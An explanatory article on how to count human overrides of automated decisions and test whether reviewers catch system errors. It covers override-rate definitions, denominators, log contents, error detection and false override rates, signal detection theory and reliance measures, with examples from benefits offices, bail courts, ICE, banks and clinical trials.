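# Measuring how often and how well people override automated decisions, with a protocol shared across teams and jurisdictions

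## What a human override is and why it is counted

A human override is a decision in which a person departs from what an automated system recommended or decided. Suppose a benefits office uses software that compares each claimant's declared income with official records and recommends refusal when the two conflict. An official opens one such case and finds a letter explaining that the claimant lost a job in March but the employer kept reporting wages until May. The official can let the refusal stand or override it by granting the claim. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives nearly the same example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where a welfare system that detects conflicting income records should alert a person and, where necessary, hand over the case.

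The recommendation to refuse is the *automated output*, meaning any decision, recommendation or score category that a system produces for one case. The official is the *reviewer*, the person with authority to accept the output or change it. Granting the claim is an *override* if the office's measuring rules, fixed in advance, treat a grant after a recommended refusal as a departure from the output. The rules need to be fixed in advance because an official may instead pay a reduced sum, or ask for more papers and wait, and an office that decided afterwards whether such acts were overrides could get almost any override count it wanted. If the official signs the refusal and the claimant later wins on appeal, that is an *appeal reversal*. It should be counted separately because it happens only when a claimant has the knowledge and stamina to appeal.

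Overrides are worth counting because a public body that uses software to issue refusals can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The number of times that official disagrees with the software is the easiest evidence to collect of whether the official is really deciding, but it is ambiguous. If officials overturn 3 refusals in 10,000, the software may be very good, or the officials may be approving its refusals without reviewing them.

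### Three arrangements

The phrase "human in the loop" is usually used for several arrangements, although an override is a different kind of act in each. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each action, from a person "on the loop", who can abort one. In many courts and welfare agencies, the person has a larger role than either, making the decision while the system only advises.

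American judges receive advice of this kind from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Its developer, Arnold Ventures, stresses that judges need not follow it (Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). An override here is a mismatch between the advice and the judge's decision. The court's records will show the same mismatch whether the judge weighed the score and rejected it or never looked at it.

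When a person must approve a decision before the system acts, the system's output is closer to a finished draft. A refusal letter, for example, waits in a queue until an official signs it. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written reason, the design of the screen can reduce the number of overrides regardless of the merits of each case.

When a person supervises a system and may intervene, the system acts unless somebody stops it. Driver assistance is a familiar example. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and adds that human judgment helps in such situations only if the operator has enough time to react. Because the system acts by default, it is impossible to tell from a log without interventions whether the supervisor watched and agreed, looked away, or reacted too late.

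### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking. Green, drawing on older research in psychology and engineering, divides the resulting mistakes into two groups. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it, as when an official refuses a claim despite an explanatory letter in the file. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an official misses an underpayment that the software did not flag. Omission errors complicate the counting of overrides because, where the system raised no alert, there may be no recorded output to override.

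Experts have this problem too. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Green reports research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

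A more recent trial tested whether doctors notice that a system has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the physicians reached the right answer despite the AI in about 58% of those cases. Only six physicians (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

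The trial also tested a popular remedy, having doctors form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, doctors who did this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This was a laboratory task on one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. The percentages therefore will not carry over to a hospital ward or a benefits office, but the doctors' failure to notice the AI's errors is harder to dismiss.

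Automation bias does not explain every unwise acceptance. The EDPS points out that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. An official in that position may have checked the file thoroughly, correctly concluded that the system was wrong, and still signed the refusal, so training that official to check harder would not help.

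The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust, in which people reject outputs they should have accepted. Green cites several experiments in which people discounted accurate recommendations from algorithms and relied on inaccurate ones. The two failings can therefore occur in the same group of people, and perhaps in the same person. In the benefits office, one notorious mistake by the software might lead officials to distrust it and start granting claims that it had rightly marked for refusal.

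The best-known evidence from practice comes from judges. Green reports that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead, and that they often decide more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Distrust of the tool may not explain this. A judge might accept the risk estimate and still prefer detention, because a released defendant who commits a crime causes the judge more trouble than a detained one who would have done no harm. The evidence does show that frequent overrides are not proof of careful review.

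### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A refusal that software issues by itself clearly falls under this article, but one that an official signs may not, depending on what part the official played in the decision.

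The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act sets no threshold for meaningful involvement, either in minutes spent or in cases changed. It permits solely automated decisions more freely than the EU text does, but requires safeguards that include human intervention.

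Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide to "disregard, override or reverse" it, and stop the system. These duties do not bind yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason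 for the delay.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is narrower and more exact about the reviewer's task. Under the chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other material such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision. The law becomes operative on 1 July 2027.

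SB 947 gives employers a reason to keep records. In a civil action over these duties, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied. Records showing that a reviewer sometimes rejected the system's outputs would presumably help. But neither SB 947 nor Article 22, Article 14 or the UK's definition of meaningful involvement requires organisations to count these rejections, so an organisation can satisfy the wording of all four without knowing how often its reviewers disagree with the system. Some regulators have, however, begun to advise on how to measure oversight.

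### Whether people can do the job

Green argues that laws of this kind rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The argument draws on 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen require that a person keep discretion over the outcome, and seven require that human input be "meaningful".

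Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions fail because any nominal human involvement may be enough to escape them, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who simply approves the system's output. People in many courts and agencies do have real discretion, but they tend to use it badly, as the judges' detention decisions suggest. The documents that call for meaningful input never define it, but they imply that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Green finds each of these either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve. Green therefore also objects on political grounds that the reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look acceptable, and that when the system does harm, the blame falls on a junior official instead of on the vendor or the agency that bought it.

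Green claims that the vast majority of research finds human oversight unreliable, but there are exceptions, including one that the article itself reports. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores reports of child neglect and abuse, an evaluation found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. People's ability to oversee a system seems to vary with the task, the information they have and the office they work in. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that oversight is unreliable and argues that its quality depends more on relations among the people around a system than on the pairing of one person with one machine. If that is right, we can learn little about one office from a result in another. Consistent with this, Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and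 that the public should be able to review that evidence, which would require someone to produce the figures.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since taken up part of this criticism in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. The committee found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, discusses this passage in *Human rights in the loop* and adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's finding is a judgment based on testimony, not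 a measurement, and it does not bind the government. The government's deadline for replying has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

If presence is not enough, an organisation needs to show what its reviewers add, and a count of overrides alone cannot show this. Suppose that two benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to refuse, of which 100 are wrong, and that officials in each office override 50. The *override rate*, the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in a stated set, is 5% in both. In the first office, 45 of the overrides reverse wrong recommendations. In the second, only 5 do, and the other 45 grant money to people who did not qualify. The *error detection rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers override, is 45% in the first office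 and 5% in the second. *Override precision*, the share of overrides that reverse a wrong output, is 90% in the first and 10% in the second. Assessing what the officials contribute therefore requires measuring both how often they override and how often they are right when they do.

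## How overrides are counted

Two offices with identical staff and software can report very different override rates if they count differently. Banks have faced this problem since at least 2006, because they use statistical models to rate borrowers and their regulators expect them to monitor how often staff change the ratings. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, describes the usual process. A model turns data about a borrower into a score, a table converts the score into a proposed grade, and a credit expert accepts that grade or assigns another. Any difference between the proposed and final grades is an override, and the rate is:

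override rate = rating actions with different proposed and final grades ÷ all rating actions in the period

This looks complete, but a bank or a benefits office still has to settle several questions before it can use the formula.

### What counts as one override

An override may change something other than a decision. In US federal supervision of convicted people, according to *Risk Assessment Overrides*, an officer overrides an assessment tool by departing from the risk level it assigned. The officer can raise someone's risk level without making any particular decision about them, whereas overriding in a bail court means making a different decision. Teams should therefore specify which output each override rate refers to.

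The override rate also depends on the unit counted, because one file can generate several outputs. Tasche counts rating actions, so a borrower whom the bank rates four times in a year counts four times. In its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), the European Central Bank tells the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, to count customers instead. Suppose a bank rates 90 sound borrowers once each and 10 troubled ones four times each, and its experts override every rating of the troubled ones. The override rate is 31% of rating actions (40 of 130) but only 10% of customers (10 of 100). Software agents raise the same issue, since users of the programming tool Claude Code reject 3% of requests for permission to take a single action but 39% of whole plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

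An office must also decide how large a change has to be to count as an override. If the software recommends refusing a €400 claim and the official pays €20, the claimant gains very little, but the decision differs from the output. In juvenile justice, whether a decision counts as an override can depend on what an agency calls detention. Tasche notes that some banks permit an override only if it moves the borrower by a minimum number of grades, because they believe people cannot reliably tell neighbouring grades apart. Some also forbid any change to the best grades. An expert who disagrees by one grade then has to accept the model's proposal and is logged as agreeing. The ECB asks banks to state whether their process allows overrides at all, which at least distinguishes banks that recorded no overrides because their experts agreed with the model from banks that ban overrides.

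The direction of an override can matter more than its size. The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, requires banks to limit overrides that lower a risk estimate but sets no limit on those that make it more cautious (*Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures*, 2017). A surplus of cautious overrides at a bank may therefore reflect the rules rather than the experts' opinion of the model.

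A single override rate can also hide a large difference between types of override. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment in only some bail cases. In the 948 cases with a visible recommendation, the judge departed from it 232 times, or 24.5%. In 162 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it. In the other 70, the judge imposed cash bail against the tool's advice. The judge thus rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for release without it. The combined rate shows neither figure, though people worried about needless detention or leniency would want one or the other.

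### Which decision is final, and whose

A reviewer can change a decision before the office sends it out. Suppose an official grants a claim on Monday against the software's advice, then restores the refusal on Tuesday after talking to a manager. The office records one override if it counts every decision entered in the software, but none if it counts only the decisions in its letters to claimants. The letter is the better basis for a headline rate because it determines what the claimant receives, but a count of letters doesn't show the manager's influence.

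At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a tool recommends whether to detain someone, and an officer and then a supervisor act on its recommendation. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman studied a 2017 change after which the tool never recommended release. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation. In those overruled cases, the officer overrode the tool but the final decision matches its output, so a log of final decisions would miss the override.

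An office that records when officers and supervisors disagree with the tool's recommendation can base its main override rate on the decision that took effect and still report how often a supervisor cancelled an override. *The Human Factor* uses records of this kind from 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016.

### What to divide by

The choice of denominator can change the override rate several times over. Suppose a system handles 10,000 benefit claims and recommends 1,000 refusals and 9,000 grants. Staff open all the refusals and 1,000 of the grants. They override 100 refusals and 20 grants, and appeals later reverse 60 more of the refusals that the system recommended. The office could truthfully publish any of four figures.

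| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | (100 + 20) ÷ 10,000 | Overrides as a share of all claims |
| 6% | (100 + 20) ÷ 2,000 | Overrides as a share of claims that staff opened |
| 10% | 100 ÷ 1,000 | Recommended refusals that staff overrode |
| 16% | (100 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | Recommended refusals that staff or an appeal reversed |

The 1.2% figure includes 8,000 grants that nobody opened and so nobody could override. It measures how much people changed the results of the whole operation, but readers can infer little from it about the reviewers. If the system handled another 9,000 grants and staff did the same work, the rate would fall to about 0.6%.

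The 6% figure excludes unopened claims, but it depends on the mix of refusals and grants that staff open. They overrode 10% of the refusals and 2% of the grants. If they opened all 9,000 grants and still overrode 2% of them, the rate would fall to 2.8%, or 280 overrides in 10,000 opened claims. The office would be checking far more claims and correcting more of them, but anyone who took a high rate as a sign of diligence would think it was doing worse.

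For a claimant who fears a wrongful refusal, 10% is the most relevant measure of what staff do, but it leaves out wrongful grants. The 2% rate for opened grants helps to estimate those only if the office says how it chose which grants to open. If staff chose at random, they would probably have overridden about 160 of the 8,000 unopened grants had they opened them. If they opened the grants that looked suspicious, the true number is probably lower, but readers cannot tell how much lower from the log alone.

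The 16% figure includes 60 refusals that staff had seen and let stand but that were later reversed on appeal, so it is not an override rate. It is still useful because it shows that at least 160 of the 1,000 recommended refusals were overturned, but it needs a cut-off date because it will rise as more appeals finish. The office must also check whether each refusal reversed on appeal was recommended by the software or introduced by staff. Staff turned 20 recommended grants into refusals, and if one of those claimants wins an appeal, the case should not count towards the 16%, because the appeal corrected the official's decision rather than the software's recommendation.

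In real caseloads, the system also sometimes gives no usable output. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports on a 2015 government review, which found that the immigration tool could make no recommendation in nearly 20% of cases in its first year. Officers overrode nearly 22% of the decisions it did make. Dividing those overrides by all cases, including those without a recommendation, would lower the rate to roughly 18%.

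To calculate the ECB's override rate, banks start with all customers in the portfolio (M). They remove customers with outdated ratings or accounts, those whose rating came from a guarantor, and those the bank should have rated but did not. The rate is the number of remaining customers with overrides divided by the total number of remaining customers (N). Banks also report the excluded groups, so a supervisor can see how much of the portfolio the rate covers. According to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024), all significant banks must submit their validation results for approved models, and the ECB collects those for credit rating models in a standardised way.

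### Cases that are neither agreement nor override

Researchers often describe a reviewer as either adhering to an AI recommendation or overriding it (for example, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), but in practice some actions are neither.

A reviewer may edit the input so that the output changes. In the benefits office, an official could correct the date on which a claimant's job ended, rerun the software, and accept its new recommendation to grant the claim. A log that stores only the last output would show agreement, although the official had prevented a wrongful refusal. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires banks to monitor cases in which staff altered inputs or excluded variables, as well as those in which they changed the rating. The ECB's definition of an override includes manual changes to the input, but only if they rest on subjective criteria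 that the model does not cover well, so correcting a typing error would apparently not qualify. This definition suits a bank that wants to know how much its experts disagree with the model, but an office that wants to know whether staff catch errors should count corrections of fact too. It can serve both purposes by keeping the first output and recording input changes in a separate category.

Cases sent elsewhere also need their own category. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on an algorithm in child protection, lists the options open to staff who receive a report about a family. They can open an investigation on a low-risk or high-risk track, recommend a prevention case, send the report to the police, or connect the family to other services. Some of these options can accompany an investigation, so a referral does not imply that staff declined to investigate. If an analyst forced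 every referral into "agreed" or "overrode", the override rate would depend mostly on how the analyst interpreted the referrals. Marking the case as transferred and linking it to the next person's decision would be more informative.

If a timer expires before anyone acts, nobody has agreed or disagreed. An office might send a refusal automatically after five days without a response, and its log could record this as an acceptance. Blocking the automated decision by default creates false overrides instead. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that when Claude Code runs without a user present, it by default denies any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged in advance for something to approve it. A count of denials would include these even though no reviewer made them. Expired cases should be included in the total number of outputs but not in the number of cases that staff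 reviewed.

The hardest case is a reviewer who agrees with the tool after reaching the same view independently. This can be common. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 75.5% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation seems to have raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Disagreement can also arise independently of the tool. A clerk who compared only the final decisions with the tool's outputs would record a 30% override rate for a judge who had seen no recommendation to override.

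An office can distinguish reviewers who follow the output from those who already agreed with it by asking for their own view before showing it to them. *Man and machine* summarises a 2019 laboratory study that did something similar and found that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. But asking for a first view takes time and may alter the decision. In the heart-sound trial, the doctors who committed to a view first did worse once the AI failed. An office could limit these problems by asking only in a random sample of cases, or it could withhold the output in a random sample, as the Dane County researchers did. By withholding the output, the office can measure its average effect but cannot determine whether it changed the decision in any one case.

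### What the log must contain

The log needs a row for every output, including the 8,000 grants that nobody opened. Each row should hold the following:

- The output as the reviewer saw it, with any score or confidence level. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. Call workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly miscalculated. If the hotline had stored only the corrected scores, many of those overrides would have looked like agreement.
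- The system version. ICE used 19 versions of its algorithm between 2012 and 2016, and Vice reports that changes in 2014 cut the override rate from nearly 22% to 7.6%. An average across versions would describe none of them.
- The reviewer's first view, if the office asked for it. Without one, nobody can calculate a figure like the 7% in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions.
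- The final decision and any earlier ones, with the person who made each. The EBA tells banks to store who performed an override and who approved it. EU banking law, which the EBA quotes in an answer to a bank's question, also requires banks to analyse how borrowers fared after overrides by a particular person.
- The reason for an override. The EBA recommends a fixed list where possible, which makes reasons easy to count, though a short free-text note can capture what the list omits.
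- The times at which the output appeared, the reviewer opened the case, and the decision took effect.
- Any later reversal, with its date and whether it undid the system's output or the reviewer's change.

The four figures in the example require only the output, the final decision, the time of opening and the later reversal. The other fields help to explain why a rate is high or low, and some cannot be recovered afterwards. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a doctor saw when overriding an AI recommendation, and whether intervention was still possible. Royce Priem replies that these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so a system must capture them then.

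### What review time can show

Review time is the interval between opening a case and deciding it. It is mainly useful for identifying what a reviewer could not have done. If an official takes four seconds to approve the refusal of a claim with a 30-page file, they did not read the file during that review. The EDPS describes content moderators who must judge flagged material within seconds, and staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme who processed automated debt notices without proper review while managers set volume targets. Very short review times across a team could alert an auditor to such conditions before any appeal does.

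A long review time proves much less, because the official may have left the screen open during lunch or spent ten minutes looking for a missing form. A short time can also be adequate if the case is simple or the official read the file the day before. Averages are even less informative. If staff spend five seconds on each of 900 refusals and 20 minutes on each of the other 100, the mean is just over two minutes, although no review took close to that long. An office should publish the distribution of review times for similar cases, especially the share of reviews that were too short for the official to read the essential documents. Even then, if managers reward longer reviews, staff can lengthen them by waiting before they click.

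### Missing records and workarounds

An override log can give the wrong rate even if every entry is accurate, because the missing cases are rarely a random selection. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups for support. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A low rate in such an office would reflect the manager's pressure more than the quality of the algorithm or the advisers' judgement. The EBA's requirement that banks set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model could create a similar pressure. The limit is meant to expose weak models, but an expert close to it has a reason to quietly adjust an input instead of recording an override, which is another reason to count input changes.

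Standing permissions keep some cases out of the log. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or set the tool to run shell commands without asking, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The 3% rejection rate therefore covers only the requests that users still see. If users mostly turn off prompts for routine actions, the rejection rate for all actions would presumably be even lower. But the users who bypass all prompts may also be the ones who would have missed a dangerous request.

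Missing reasons make it hard to judge whether an override was right. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that ICE released 11,754 (about 3%) of the 339,478 people whom its tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In a statistical sample of 266 of those releases, the inspector general found that 190 (71%) lacked a sufficient justification. The count of overrides may be sound, but for most of them the file doesn't show whether the officer had noticed something that the tool missed.

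An office can find some of the missing overrides by comparing its log with records staff keep for other purposes. In the example, the payment system should show 100 claims that the office paid at first decision despite a recommended refusal. If it shows 140, staff granted 40 claims by a route the log did not capture, and the true override rate for refusals is 14% instead of 10%.

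## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

An override log shows how often officials disagreed with the software, but not whether they were right. To find out, someone has to establish the correct answer for each case without relying on the software or the official, because officials make mistakes too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI models and people both extracted quality measures from hospital records. When they disagreed, the people were wrong nearly half the time. In the benefits office, a panel of senior staff could review the files again without seeing the software's recommendation or the official's decision.

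Suppose the panel rechecks the 1,000 refusals the software recommended in the earlier example and finds that 150 were wrong. Officials overrode 100 of the 1,000, and 75 of those overrides reversed a wrong refusal.

### Four outcomes and three rates

With two possible decisions and a known right answer, a review can end in four ways. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call them correct and wrong adherence and correct and wrong overriding. In the benefits office they look like this:

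| | Official let the refusal stand | Official overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal was wrong | 75 (missed errors) | 75 (caught errors) | 150 |
| Refusal was correct | 825 | 25 (false overrides) | 850 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The table gives the error detection rate and override precision, and also the *false override rate*, the share of the system's correct outputs that reviewers override:

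- Error detection rate = 75 ÷ 150 = 50%
- False override rate = 25 ÷ 850 = 2.9%
- Override precision = 75 ÷ 100 = 75%

Any of these measures can mislead if published alone. An official who reversed one glaring mistake and approved everything else would have a precision of 100% but a detection rate below 1%. An official who overrode every refusal would have a detection rate of 100%, but a false override rate of 100% and a precision of 15%.

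The reviews reduced the number of wrong decisions from 150 to 100, because officials missed 75 errors and introduced 25. Accuracy therefore rose from 85% to 90%. The gain equals the number of caught errors minus the number of false overrides, divided by the total number of cases. When only two decisions are possible, reviewers therefore improve accuracy if more than half of their overrides are right and reduce it if fewer than half are.

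The software's error rate partly determines whether they pass that test. Suppose the vendor improves the software so that only 20 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, while officials keep the same detection and false override rates. They now catch 10 errors but wrongly overturn about 29 of the 980 correct refusals. Review therefore raises wrong decisions from 20 to 39, and the precision of their overrides falls to 26%. In general, review reduces errors only if the software's error rate is above F ÷ (D + F), where D is the detection rate and F is the false override rate. For these officials, the threshold is 5.6%.

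Real officials would probably change their behaviour as the software improved. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones. An office should therefore measure the rates again after a major update.

### What each mistake costs

A simple count of errors gives wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equal weight. The office may consider a wrongful refusal worse, because a family refused in error could miss the rent, while a wrongful grant costs public money that the office can sometimes recover. Suppose it gives each wrongful refusal a weight of 5 and each wrongful grant a weight of 1. The software's recommendations alone would have a weighted total of 750 (150 × 5). After review, the total is 400, with 375 from missed errors and 25 from false overrides.

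An office that worried mainly about fraud might reverse the weights. The weighted error total would then be 150 for the recommendations alone and 200 for the reviewed decisions, so the same reviews would make things worse. These officials remove three wrongful refusals for every wrongful grant they introduce, so their work is worthwhile as long as a wrongful grant counts less than three times as much as a wrongful refusal. This ignores their salaries, which a full calculation would include. The weights are a policy judgment, and the office should choose them before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick weights that make its reviewers look useful.

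### When an override replaces one wrong answer with another

When the software recommends an amount of money, an official can reject a wrong output and still make a wrong decision. Suppose it recommends €300 a month for a claimant who is entitled to €420, and the official pays €380. The official overrode a wrong output, so the override counts towards override precision, but the claimant still receives €40 a month too little.

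When people choose among several answers, their overrides can often be wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They rejected the recommendation in 104 of these, but only 33 of the 104 final diagnoses were correct. In the other 71, either the AI was right or both were wrong in different ways.

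An office with more than two possible decisions should therefore report how many overrides changed a wrong output and how many produced the right answer. If officials often spot a wrong figure but replace it with another wrong one, they probably need help with the calculation more than a warning about automation bias.

### Ability and willingness to override

Two offices can have different detection rates even if their staff are equally good at telling right refusals from wrong ones, because one group may be more willing to override. Signal detection theory, which Schoeffer and colleagues mention as one way of studying how people detect AI errors, separates this willingness from the ability to tell right refusals from wrong ones.

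The theory assumes that each file leaves the official with some degree of suspicion. Wrong refusals tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but there is overlap, because some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones look perfectly normal. The official overrides when suspicion passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity* (written d′) measures how well the official's suspicion separates wrong refusals from correct ones. The *criterion* (c) measures how much suspicion it takes to trigger an override. Researchers calculate both from the same two rates:

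d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 2.9% becomes about −1.89. The officials in the example have a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.9. A positive criterion means they lean towards letting refusals stand.

Suppose a manager urges the reviewers to override more readily but gives them no training, so their sensitivity stays the same. If their detection rate rises to 70%, the formula implies that their false override rate rises to about 8.6%. They catch 105 errors instead of 75 but introduce 73 instead of 25, so the total number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 118. With wrongful refusals weighted at 5, however, the total weighted harm falls from 400 to 298.

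Training might do better than the campaign. If officials learned to read payslips properly and caught 70% of errors without any more false overrides, only 70 wrong decisions would remain. If a report gave only the new detection rate of 70%, readers could not tell the training's effect from the campaign's.

A recent experiment shows why the distinction is useful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice improved participants' overall record of following good advice and rejecting bad advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

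The formulas make the simplifying assumption that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, and they fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens when there are only a few cases. An office can benefit from the theory without publishing d′, but it needs to test reviewers on correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because someone who rejected everything would get full marks on a test with only wrong outputs.

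### Whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind

Researchers who study how people work with AI often describe the goal as *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The detection and false override rates measure this from final decisions alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object that such rates, like override rates, count it as reliance when a person merely happens to agree with the advice. They also see an ethical difference between someone who is misled by bad advice and someone who would have made the same mistake without it.

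They therefore ask for the person's own view first, look only at cases in which it differs from the advice, and calculate two rates. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment that adopted the same approach, sets them out as ratios. In plain terms:

- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong
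- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right

Suppose the benefits office had asked officials for a first view on all 1,000 files. Officials initially favoured granting 100 of the 150 claims that the software wrongly refused. They kept that view in 75 cases and switched to refusal in 25, so their relative self-reliance is 75%. They also initially favoured granting 60 of the 850 claims that the software correctly refused. They switched to refusal in 35 of these cases and kept their view in 25, so their relative AI reliance is 58%.

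This separates two kinds of missed error that the 50% detection rate combines. Of the 75 errors that officials missed, 25 were in cases they had judged correctly before the software's recommendation changed their minds. In the other 50, their initial judgment matched the software's, so they would have made the same mistake without it. Encouraging officials to trust their own judgment might help with the first 25 but not with the rest.

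The approach also discards a lot of cases. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those in which the person's first view matches the advice, because such cases don't show who relied on whom. Yet people sometimes change their minds even then. In the ear study, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. In 33 of these, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the AI had also been right. The two relative rates would leave out all 33.

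Later work has not settled on a single measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged reliance from final decisions, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third approach that also classifies cases in which the person and the AI initially agree. The experiments also differed in what they reported, with sixteen giving the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen a rate for accepting wrong advice, and ten relative AI reliance. Readers can't convert one of these figures into another without the underlying counts, which is a good reason to publish the counts.

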